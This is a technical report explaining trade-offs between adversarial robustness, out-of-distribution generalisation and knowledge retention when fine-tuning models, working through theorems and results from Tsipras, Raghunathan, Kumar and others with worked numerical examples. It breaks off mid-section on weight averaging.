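# Trade-offs between adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution generalisation and knowledge retention in fine-tuned language models

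## Three kinds of robustness and what a trade-off between them is

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model on a narrower body of data, to make it good at one task or change how it behaves. Developers fine-tune models to sort reviews, write code, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. They usually also want the model to withstand inputs that someone has altered to mislead it (adversarial robustness), to keep working when data for the same task come from a new source (out-of-distribution, or OOD, generalisation), and to keep the abilities it had before (knowledge retention). Training that improves one of these can weaken another. It is harder to tell whether this trade-off is unavoidable, partly because researchers use the same words for different measurements.

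### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's parameters, often billions of numbers, until it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. Most of the model's knowledge of history, chemistry or grammar comes from this stage. Fine-tuning starts from those parameters. "Base model" will mean the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, even if someone has fine-tuned it before.

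The plainest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Someone collects pairs of an input $x$ and a good answer $y$, and training raises the probability that the model gives to each answer. Nam, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Learning from the Undesirable*, write the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

$$\ell_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

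Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset, $T$ for the length of the answer in tokens and $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer before token $t$. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability close to 1, and a lot if that probability was low.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule rewards them. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, give a loss that, in the notation used for SFT, comes to

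$$\ell_{\text{RL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[-A(x,y)\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right],\qquad x\text{ from }\mathcal{D},\quad y\text{ from }p_\theta$$

where $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer $y$. Two things differ from SFT. The answers $y$ come from the model itself, which makes this on-policy training, and each carries a weight $A(x,y)$, its reward relative to other answers to the same question. A bad answer gets a negative weight, so training makes it less likely.

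Either method can change every parameter or only a few. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix $W_0$ becomes $W_0+BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a typical width of 4096 and a typical rank (inner dimension) of 8. At these sizes, $B$ and $A$ together hold 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, compared with nearly 16.8 million in the full matrix. Freezing the pretrained weights does not by itself preserve the model's knowledge, because the addition changes what the layer computes.

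### Accuracy under attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the model err, within limits that should leave the right answer unchanged. For text, *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists misspellings ("plcae" for "place"), word substitutions, paraphrases and fixed phrases that an attacker can attach to any input. All of these rest on the assumption that the edit doesn't change the meaning. If a substitution turns an enthusiastic review into a lukewarm one, a classifier is right to change its label, but the test still counts the change as an error.

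Researchers report either accuracy on the altered inputs (higher is better) or the attack success rate (lower is better). For chat models, the attack success rate is the share of attacks that produce the forbidden behaviour. A model that refused every request would score zero, so a serious test also measures over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

A model's adversarial robustness score depends on which model the attack was designed against. In *ROAST*, Kim, Mao and colleagues (2023) built part of their test by attacking ordinarily fine-tuned models, then ran every model they compared on the resulting texts. This takes little compute and gives every model the same test. But an attacker who can probe a particular model will usually find texts that it handles worse, so scores on a fixed set like this are best read as upper estimates of robustness.

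Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the formulation that most later work builds on. For $n$ training examples it reads

$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\;L(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,y_i)$$

$L$ is the loss on one example, $\delta_i$ is the alteration to the $i$-th example and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of alterations that the attacker may use. For an image, $\mathcal{S}$ might let every pixel change by some tiny amount. Training then alternates between two jobs:

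1. With the parameters fixed, search for the alteration that hurts most. Mądry and colleagues step repeatedly in the direction that raises the loss, and after each step pull the input back inside the allowed set.
2. With that alteration fixed, update the parameters to lower the loss on the altered example.

If the loss is small even for the worst alterations, no allowed attack can succeed. This guarantee covers only the alterations in $\mathcal{S}$, and it is hard to achieve. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, the best network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 46% of images correctly under their strongest attacks.

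Text poses an extra problem because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. Researchers can instead search over word substitutions or alter the embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts its tokens. Kim and colleagues alter the embeddings in a single step, then train on the original and altered versions together. No user could type such an input, so the resistance may not carry over to real misspellings and needs to be tested on them. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) credits adversarial training with resistance to the types of attack used in training, which is much narrower than general resistance.

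### New data and old abilities

To measure OOD generalisation, researchers train a model on one dataset and test it on others for the same task. Kim and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and averaged their accuracy over five other sentiment datasets. BOSS, a benchmark described in *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), covers five language tasks, each with one training dataset and three shifted ones. Accuracy on the shifted data is a better measure than the gap between accuracy on familiar and shifted data, which can mislead because a model that does poorly on both has a small gap.

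Retention is how well a model still performs, after fine-tuning, on tasks that the fine-tuning did not train. A common measure is the MMLU benchmark. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it to test knowledge acquired in pretraining. MMLU has four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Guessing earns 25%, the largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% in 2020, and the estimate for human experts was about 90%. The change in score matters more than the absolute score, so researchers test the model before and after fine-tuning and count the drop as forgetting.

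One test cannot cover everything a model could do, so most studies use several. Shenfeld and colleagues add five benchmarks to MMLU, among them tests of coding and of following instructions. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, condense their results into an average relative change,

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\frac{a_i^{\text{after}}-a_i^{\text{before}}}{a_i^{\text{before}}}$$

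where $a_i$ is the score on the $i$-th of the $T-1$ untrained tasks. A fall from 60 to 54 counts as −10%. An average like this can hide the collapse of a single ability behind small gains elsewhere.

Papers use "out-of-domain" to mean different things. Kim and colleagues use it for other datasets for the same task. Nam and colleagues fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and called other maths datasets "in-domain", so their in-domain scores are close to what Kim and colleagues call out-of-domain. Their own "out-of-domain" results come from a broad set of tests that includes general knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Below, OOD generalisation always means performance on the trained task with data from a new source or of a new kind, and retention always means performance on untrained tasks.

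Performance on new datasets for the same task and performance on other tasks can move in opposite directions, so a single "out-of-domain" average can hide both changes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, measured the two separately in Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. After fine-tuning on a classification task, the model mostly matched or beat the base model on new datasets for that task, but it typically failed when asked to generate text. After fine-tuning on a generation task, such as writing summaries, it did worse than the base model on new datasets for that task but generally kept its ability to classify.

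Some cases are hard to classify. Wu and colleagues trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, and counted GSM8K among the untrained tasks, though by the rule just given it tests the same skill on a different kind of problem. Papers also differ on where to draw the line between shifted and adversarial data. *Robustness in Large Language Models* lists DynaSent, a dataset built to make sentiment classifiers fail, among the OOD benchmarks, while Kim and colleagues count data collected that way towards adversarial robustness. Li and colleagues treat adversarial examples as one kind of OOD data. This report calls data adversarial if it was deliberately altered or selected to make a model err.

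### Distance from the base model

Many methods for protecting retention try to keep the fine-tuned model close to the base model, and the usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given input $x$, with $\pi_0$ the base model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

The sum runs over all possible outputs $y$. It is zero when each output has the same probability under both models, and it grows as their output distributions become more different.

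The divergence depends on which model comes first. Suppose the base model gives "yes" and "no" 50% each and the fine-tuned model gives them 90% and 10%. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.51 with the base model first and 0.37 with the fine-tuned model first. If the fine-tuned model instead gives "no" zero probability, the first value becomes infinite, while the second rises only to 0.69. Putting the base model first therefore penalises the loss of outputs that had some probability under the base model, while the reverse order penalises new outputs that were unlikely under it. Shenfeld and colleagues put the base model first and average over inputs from the new task.

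KL divergence is also used in adversarial training. Kim and colleagues penalise it, in both directions, between a model's predictions on an original input and on the altered version. It does not measure any of the three goals in either role; for example, a model can move some distance from its base and still know everything it knew.

### Three claims behind one word

People who report a trade-off may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

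A trade-off between accuracy and adversarial robustness can mean that no model can maximise both. Vassilev states this in slides for a presentation hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Establishing it requires a proof that covers every possible model, for a stated distribution of data and a stated set of attacks. Experiments are not enough, because a model that nobody has trained might maximise both. Even if such a proof is valid, a model that is well short of what is possible can still improve on both.

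Experiments can show that a particular training method does not give two properties together, but this takes many runs, because each choice of settings, such as the learning rate (the size of each update) or the number of passes through the data, strikes a different balance between learning and forgetting. Comparing one run of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with one of reinforcement learning (RL) therefore proves little. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models across the settings of each method and compared the best balances that each could reach. In a toy task, they also trained with SFT on the correct labels closest to what the base model would have produced. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL did, so the forgetting they had seen under SFT depended on which answers it trained on.

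**This model lost one kind of robustness while gaining another.** Measurements before and after training are enough to show this, if researchers repeat the training with different random seeds to see how much the scores vary by chance. In the sentiment experiments of Kim and colleagues, the adversarial fine-tuning method RIFT scored 70.7% on adversarial data, against 66.3% for ordinary fine-tuning, but 89.6% on shifted data, against 91.8%. Over three seeds, the shifted scores had standard deviations of 0.25 points or less, so the loss looks real. The gain is less certain, since the adversarial score of ordinary fine-tuning had a standard deviation of more than two points. ROAST, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, scored 72.6% on adversarial data and 92.4% on shifted data in the same comparison, so RIFT's loss on shifted data was avoidable.

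Some apparent trade-offs are caused by bad training. Wu and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3 8B Instruct on reference solutions to short programming problems. The model's scores on other tasks fell by 35% on average, and its score on the programming problems also fell, by 2%, so the forgetting came with no improvement in programming. When they computed the loss without the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, the programming score rose by 3% with almost no forgetting.

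### Four invented models

An example with made-up figures shows how to tell these situations apart. Suppose a team has fine-tuned one base model in four ways and measured accuracy, in per cent, on all three goals.

| Model | Training | Under attack | Same task, new data | Untrained tasks |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | ordinary SFT | 40 | 82 | 58 |
| B | adversarial fine-tuning | 65 | 76 | 50 |
| C | adversarial fine-tuning with a penalty for leaving the base model | 60 | 78 | 61 |
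| D | adversarial fine-tuning with a poor learning rate | 58 | 75 | 49 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. B and C both dominate D, so someone who cares only about these three scores has no reason to choose D. No model in the table dominates A, B or C, since A is best on new data, B under attack and C on untrained tasks. These three models form the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which any alternative that is better on one goal is worse on another.

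Suppose the team had trained only A and D. It would have reported that adversarial fine-tuning gains 18 points under attack but loses 7 on new data and 9 on untrained tasks. That is true of those two models, but C resists attacks slightly better than D while losing only 4 points on new data and none on untrained tasks compared with A.

Leaving out a goal can also mislead. Without the column for new data, C dominates A, and adversarial fine-tuning with a penalty seems to have no downside. Without the column for attacks, A dominates B, because B's only advantage is against attacks. A paper that measures only two of the three goals can make either mistake even if its numbers are accurate.

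Which of A, B and C is best depends on how much the team values each goal, which the table doesn't show. The team would have to decide this before training if it used a weighted sum of losses. The table also doesn't show the limits of what is achievable. If someone later trained a model that scored 67, 83 and 62, it would dominate all four models, and the old frontier would have been only the best of what the team had tried.

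## A classifier that cannot be both accurate and resistant to perturbation

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that no model can maximise both accuracy and adversarial robustness on one particular data distribution. The distribution is artificial and simple enough to work through by hand, and researchers have argued since about how closely real data resemble it.

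### One strong feature and many weak ones

Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ numbers, called features, from which a classifier must guess the label:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y&\text{with probability }p\\-y&\text{with probability }1-p\end{cases}\qquad\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,1)$$

The strong feature $x_1$ matches the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean slightly above zero ($\eta$) if the label is +1, or slightly below zero ($-\eta$) if it is −1.

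With $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the noise in different features is independent, so averaging cancels most of it. The average of all 10,000 features has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$ = 0.01, while its mean stays 0.03 on the correct side of zero. The average has the wrong sign only if the noise pushes it more than three standard deviations in the wrong direction, so a classifier that uses this sign is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only $x_1$.

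Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$. This is much smaller than the noise in each weak feature, and far too small to turn $x_1$ from +1 to −1. The attacker subtracts 0.06 from every weak feature when the label is +1 and adds 0.06 when it is −1. Averaging cancels independent noise but not a shift that all the features share, so the centre of the average moves from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and accuracy drops from 99.87% to 0.13%.

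### Why a cleverer classifier doesn't help

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ on this distribution has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against an attacker with $\varepsilon\ge 2\eta$. "Any classifier" includes a neural network of any size trained on unlimited data.

The proof rests on the fact that the attack gives the weak features exactly the distribution that they would have under the opposite label. Call an ordinary example "agreeing" if $x_1$ matches its label, and "disagreeing" if it doesn't. After the attack, an agreeing example with label +1 looks just like an unaltered disagreeing example with label −1. No classifier can tell them apart, so whatever it gets right on one it gets wrong on the other. If $e_a$ and $e_d$ are its error rates on unaltered agreeing and disagreeing examples, then

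$$\text{ordinary error}=p\,e_a+(1-p)\,e_d\le\delta$$
$$\text{accuracy under this attack}=(1-p)\,e_a+p\,e_d$$

Since $p$ is at least one half, each term in the second line is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the corresponding term in the first, which gives the theorem.

For $p$ = 0.95 the factor is 0.95/0.05 = 19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy ($\delta$ = 0.01) has at most 19% accuracy under attack. Counting examples gives the same bound. Disagreeing examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 1% error can be wrong on at most a fifth of them. It can therefore be right on at most about a fifth of the attacked agreeing examples, which make up the other 95%, and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

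| Accuracy on unaltered data | Upper bound on accuracy under attack |
|---:|---:|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The classifier that uses only $x_1$ achieves the results in the first row. Adversarial training also produces this classifier, at least for the linear classifier that Tsipras and colleagues analysed. When the weak features are slightly stronger ($\eta\ge4/\sqrt d$), ordinary training gives over 99% accuracy without an attack and less than 1% with one, while adversarial training does not use the weak features and gives 95% in both cases.

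Other distributions produce milder conflicts. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied simplified transformers that learn a new task from examples in the prompt. He proved that adversarial pretraining can give them the best possible robustness on unseen tasks, but can lower their ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data. For each task, the most accurate classifier weights the features by $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ contains their average signals and $\Sigma$ contains their variances and covariances. The most robust classifier uses $(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\tau$ grows with the attack's strength.

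Suppose there are two independent features with signal 1 and variances 0.1 and 1. The accurate classifier weights them 10 to 1. If the attacker can move the input by up to about 1.04, $\tau$ is 1 and the robust classifier weights them 1.8 to 1. Switching from the accurate classifier to the robust one lowers ordinary accuracy from 99.95% to 99.3% and raises accuracy under attack from 57% to 72%. If the variances were equal, the two classifiers would be the same.

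So necessary conflicts exist, and their size depends on the distribution. In their conference abstract, Tsipras and colleagues claim "an inherent tension" between accuracy and robustness in general, but in the longer version they write only that one "may exist". Their proof supports the more cautious wording, because it covers a single invented distribution. In their experiments on real images from CIFAR10, ordinary training gave 92.2% accuracy. Adversarial training, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 8/255 of its range, gave 79.6% on unaltered images and 41.9% under attack. The lower accuracy on unaltered images could come from a necessary conflict or from a training method that does worse than it could.

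### Do real classes overlap?

The two classes overlap in the toy distribution, where any values of the weak features can occur with either label. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether this is true of images. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images from different classes was 0.212 apart, while attackers in standard experiments may change each value by up to 0.031. After they set aside a few duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distance between classes was more than twice the change allowed to attackers in all four datasets they examined.

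If possible members of different classes always lie at least $2r$ apart, a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists. It assigns each input to the class with the closest possible member. An attacker who moves an input by less than $r$ leaves it closer to its own class than to any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in image classification is "not intrinsic".

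Their measurements are weaker evidence for this than they look, because a sample from the toy distribution would pass the same test. In a sample of 50,000 examples with $d$ = 10,000, any two examples will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one weak feature, because there are so many features, and the attack is only 0.06. The sample therefore looks widely separated, even though the theorem applies to the distribution it came from. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a finite dataset doesn't prove separation in the whole distribution. They have to assume that the dataset is representative in this respect, which is plausible for clear photographs of ships and frogs, but they didn't measure it.

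Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, allow classes to overlap. They compare the boundary of the most accurate classifier with that of the best classifier under attacks of size $\varepsilon$, without restricting the shape of either. For distributions that meet certain smoothness conditions, the boundaries are at most on the order of $\sqrt\varepsilon$ apart, or $\varepsilon$ if the most accurate classifier's boundary is also smooth. They describe Tsipras and colleagues' result as one about linear classifiers, although its main theorem covers every classifier.

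The two results are compatible. The toy distribution does not meet the smoothness conditions, since $x_1$ takes only two values. More importantly, a small movement of the boundary can still reclassify many examples if they lie close to it. In the toy distribution nearly all of them do, so changing each weak feature by 0.06 can move almost any example across the boundary.

### Too little data

Even if a robust and accurate classifier exists, training may not find it. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 99.8% of its training images correctly, and about 93% of them under attack. On new images, it classified 83.5% correctly, and 43.5% under attack. The network was flexible enough to fit the training images robustly, but most of that robustness didn't generalise. They also trained a network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, using an adversarial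 training method called TRADES. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%, so at least part of the original shortfall was avoidable.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, even on a simple distribution. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues showed in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) that extra training examples can make a model less accurate even when their labels are correct. Their example is a linear regression with three coefficients, fitted by taking the smallest coefficients that match the training data.

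1. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 0, $c$), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1). The model learns $c$ and sets the other two coefficients to zero. It is wrong about the first and, by luck, right about the second.
2. Add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 1. The first two coefficients must now add up to 1, and the smallest choice is 0.5 each. The error in the first coefficient has halved, but there is a new error in the second.
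3. If the second feature varies much more than the first in ordinary data (its variance has to be over three times as large), the new error outweighs the gain and ordinary accuracy falls.

With enough data, the model would learn all three coefficients, and the problem would disappear. Adversarial training adds examples in a similar way, so some of the resulting loss of accuracy may come from how a model interpolates between too few examples.

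Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training, in which an ordinarily trained model labels a large set of unlabelled images and a new model trains adversarially on those images together with the original data. They proved that this removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled images, it raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 91.8%, and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. Ordinary training was still more accurate on unperturbed images, at 95.2%.

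It is unclear whether more data would eliminate the accuracy cost of adversarial training. Raghunathan and colleagues found that this cost shrinks on CIFAR-10 as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved accuracy when data were scarce but reduced it when data were plentiful. Both results could be part of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, against a weak attacker, the cost can first grow with the amount of data and then vanish. However, neither experiment used enough data to show the cost vanishing.

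The theory also requires very large datasets. Morris and colleagues extend their guarantee to finite datasets if the number of examples is at least of order $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For ten features ($d = 10$) and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is at least $10^{15}$ examples. This is only what their proof requires, and fewer may be enough in practice. Measured gaps between robust and ordinary image models have narrowed over the years, but *VanillaBench* (2026) still finds a substantial gap, especially on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

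### Which answer is right after the attack?

Every result so far counts a prediction as wrong if it differs from the label of the original input. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the usual training loss takes this too far. Write $p_d(y\mid x)$ for the true probability of label $y$ given input $x$, and $p_\theta$ for the model's estimate. For each $x$, adversarial training in effect minimises

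$$\max_{x'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x')\big)$$

over altered inputs $x'$, with the true distribution first in the divergence. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 90% for the original image and 80% for a slightly blurred one. The loss pushes the model towards 90% on both, so a model that gave the correct 80% would incur a penalty. Pang and colleagues replace $p_d(y\mid x)$ with $p_d(y\mid x')$, which makes the true probabilities the best possible answer.

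This removes the conflict from the loss, but it doesn't refute the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, which concerns how often a classifier picks the right label, not the probabilities it assigns. Pang and colleagues also use this standard measure in their own tests, assuming that an attack never changes the most likely label. In the toy distribution, the attack does change it. With $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.03, the weak features of a typical example favour the true label by about 65 million to one. After the attack they favour the opposite label by the same odds, while $x_1$ favours the true label by only 19 to one, so a classifier that switches its answer is following the evidence correctly.

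Whether that should count as an error depends on what the attacker did. If the attacker turned a cat into a dog, the new answer is right. If the attacker tampered with the camera, the animal is still a cat and the classifier is wrong, even if its inference was reasonable. Security is usually concerned with the second case, where the toy example's conflict between accuracy and robustness remains.

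The new definition led to better training. Pang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in TRADES with a squared difference and capped very large losses. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.5% to 83.8%, while robust accuracy stayed about the same (49.1% and 49.6%). They acknowledge that a trade-off can persist when data are limited.

### Synonyms instead of pixels

Raghunathan and colleagues define an allowed alteration as one that leaves the probabilities of the labels unchanged, and give synonym replacement as an example. The attack in the toy example of Tsipras and colleagues is not allowed under that definition, because it makes the two classes indistinguishable. After a synonym swap that keeps the meaning of a film review, a reader can still tell whether the reviewer liked the film. If meaning determines the label, someone who judges by meaning alone can be both accurate and robust,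 so the toy example does not by itself prove anything about language models.

An exception arises when a text's meaning doesn't determine its label. Suppose the task is to predict a reviewer's star rating, and enthusiasts write "film" instead of "movie" slightly more often than others do. Swapping the words keeps the meaning but removes a clue about the rating. A classifier that combines thousands of such clues could be more accurate than one that ignores them, but an attacker could mislead it by swapping synonyms. This is the same conflict as in the toy example, limited to reviews whose meaning leaves the rating in doubt.

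A language model may also rely on such clues when it doesn't need them. Fine-tuning reinforces anything that helps predict the labels in the training set, and a few thousand reviews may not be enough to separate meaning from habits of wording. Any accuracy that a fine-tuned model such as BERT loses under synonym attacks therefore depends on the model and how it was trained, and might change with a different method.

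## Full fine-tuning against training only the last layer

Fine-tuning can make a model worse on shifted data even when training could have produced a model that handles both familiar and shifted data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of adapting a pretrained network to a new task: full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, and linear probing, which updates only the last layer. Full fine-tuning usually did better than linear probing on familiar data and worse on shifted data. Kumar and colleagues propose that the path training takes causes this, whereas the conflict that Tsipras and colleagues proved comes from the data and applies to every model.

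In a classification network, the lower layers turn an input into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer, called the head, weights those numbers to produce an answer. Pretraining supplies good lower layers, but the new task has its own labels and so needs a new head, which developers usually initialise at random.

### One feature and two kinds of input

In a simplified example, the network has a single feature, with the value $b_1$ on training inputs and $b_2$ on shifted inputs. The head is one number, $v$, so the prediction is $v\,b_1$ on training inputs and $v\,b_2$ on shifted ones. The correct answer is 1 in both cases, and pretraining has produced a perfect feature, with $b_1=b_2=1$. A head of $v=1$ would then be right on both kinds of input, but the head starts at a random value, say $v=0.2$.

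If only the head can change, training raises $v$ from 0.2 to 1, and both predictions are correct.

Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together to reduce the squared error $(v\,b_1-1)^2$. It leaves $b_2$ at 1, because no training input depends on it. With infinitesimally small steps, which theorists call gradient flow, the two numbers change at the rates

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=2\,b_1\,(1-v\,b_1)\qquad\qquad \frac{db_1}{dt}=2\,v\,(1-v\,b_1)$$

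Multiply the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b_1$, and the right-hand sides become equal. So $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ grow at the same rate, and $v^2-b_1^2$ keeps its starting value of $0.04-1=-0.96$. Training ends when $v\,b_1=1$. Putting $b_1=1/v$ into the invariant gives

$$v^2-\frac{1}{v^2}=-0.96\quad\Rightarrow\quad v\approx0.79,\quad b_1\approx1.26$$

The prediction is now exactly right on training inputs, but on shifted inputs it is $0.79\times1$, which is 21% too low. Fine-tuning made part of the correction by changing the feature instead of the head, and the feature changed only for inputs that training covered. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

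Stopping earlier would make the shifted prediction even lower, because $v$ climbs steadily towards 0.79. Predictions on shifted inputs would be right only if $v$ reached 1. Full fine-tuning from this starting point therefore can't be right on both kinds of input, because at $v = 1$ the invariant would force $b_1$ up to 1.4, making training predictions 40% too high.

Kumar and colleagues prove the general version by the same argument, for networks with many features whose lower layers are linear. At every moment of full fine-tuning, the error on shifted data satisfies

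$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt k}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\;\varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

The important quantities are $\varphi$, the distance between the initial head and the correct one, and $\epsilon$, the error in the pretrained features. Of the others, $k$ is the number of features, $w_\star$ is the vector of true coefficients, $\cos\theta$ measures how much the features depend on directions absent from the training data, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how much the shifted data vary in the direction where they vary least. The bound becomes trivial if the head starts in the right place, because $\varphi$ is then zero, or if the pretrained features are poor, because $\epsilon$ then outweighs the first term.

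### Training the head first

The role of $\varphi$ suggests a remedy, which is to train the head alone and then fine-tune all the parameters from there. In the one-feature example, the first stage brings $v$ to 1. The training error is then zero, so the second stage changes no parameters and both predictions stay at 1.

That example makes the second stage look pointless, because the pretrained feature was perfect. Suppose instead that there are two kinds of training input, and that the feature is 10% too low on one (0.9) and 10% too high on the other (1.1), while it is still 1 on shifted inputs. No single $v$ fits both training inputs. The invariant now subtracts the squares of both training features from $v^2$, and the same calculation gives these predictions, where the right answer is always 1:

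| Method | First training input | Second training input | Shifted input |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| head only | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.99 |
| everything, starting from $v$ = 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| head first, then everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Training the head first leaves only small errors for the second stage, so the features change just enough to correct them. If the head instead starts at 0.2, the features also have to change to compensate for the poorly fitted head.

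Kumar and colleagues prove that training the head first, then the whole model, keeps the error on shifted data at zero when the pretrained features are perfect, but training the head alone would do equally well in that case. They give no upper bound on the error for imperfect features, so the case for training the head first rests on experiments.

### Ten shifts in image data

All of those experiments used images. In one, the network learned to classify satellite photographs of North America and then had to classify photographs of Africa and Europe. In another it learned from sketches, and the test used photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object. A third trained on black bears and sloth bears, among other animals, and tested on brown bears and polar bears. Altogether there were six training datasets and ten shifted test sets, with these average accuracies in per cent:

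| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---:|---:|
| full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The gap between the first two rows on shifted data averages seven points but varies widely between test sets. Training only the head led by 18 to 24 points on three of the ten: DomainNet (the one that starts from sketches) and two difficult variants of ImageNet, a standard set of over a million labelled photographs. On the other seven, its average lead was little more than one point. Full fine-tuning won on two of these, both made to resemble the training data as closely as possible, including CIFAR-10.1, where it led by almost ten points. It also won on the animal dataset, by 71% to 66% on shifted images, when Kumar and colleagues started from a network with weaker pretrained features. Both exceptions fit the theory, which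 predicts that training only the head will do better when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large.

The theory also predicts that early stopping won't close the gap. Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and the stopping point, which no developer could do in practice. Even then, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for head-only training.

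The direct evidence for distortion is mixed. On the animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. Familiar features moved more, as predicted, but shifted features still moved almost 90% as far, whereas in the theory they don't move at all in the directions that training never covered. Head-first training moved both by about 0.001. The experiments therefore support the view that large feature movements do harm, but they give much weaker support to the idea that the harm comes from familiar features moving while shifted ones stay put.

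### Averaging the old and new weights

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a remedy that works after training has finished. They take the parameters $\theta_0$ of the base model and $\theta_1$ of the fine-tuned one, and use

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

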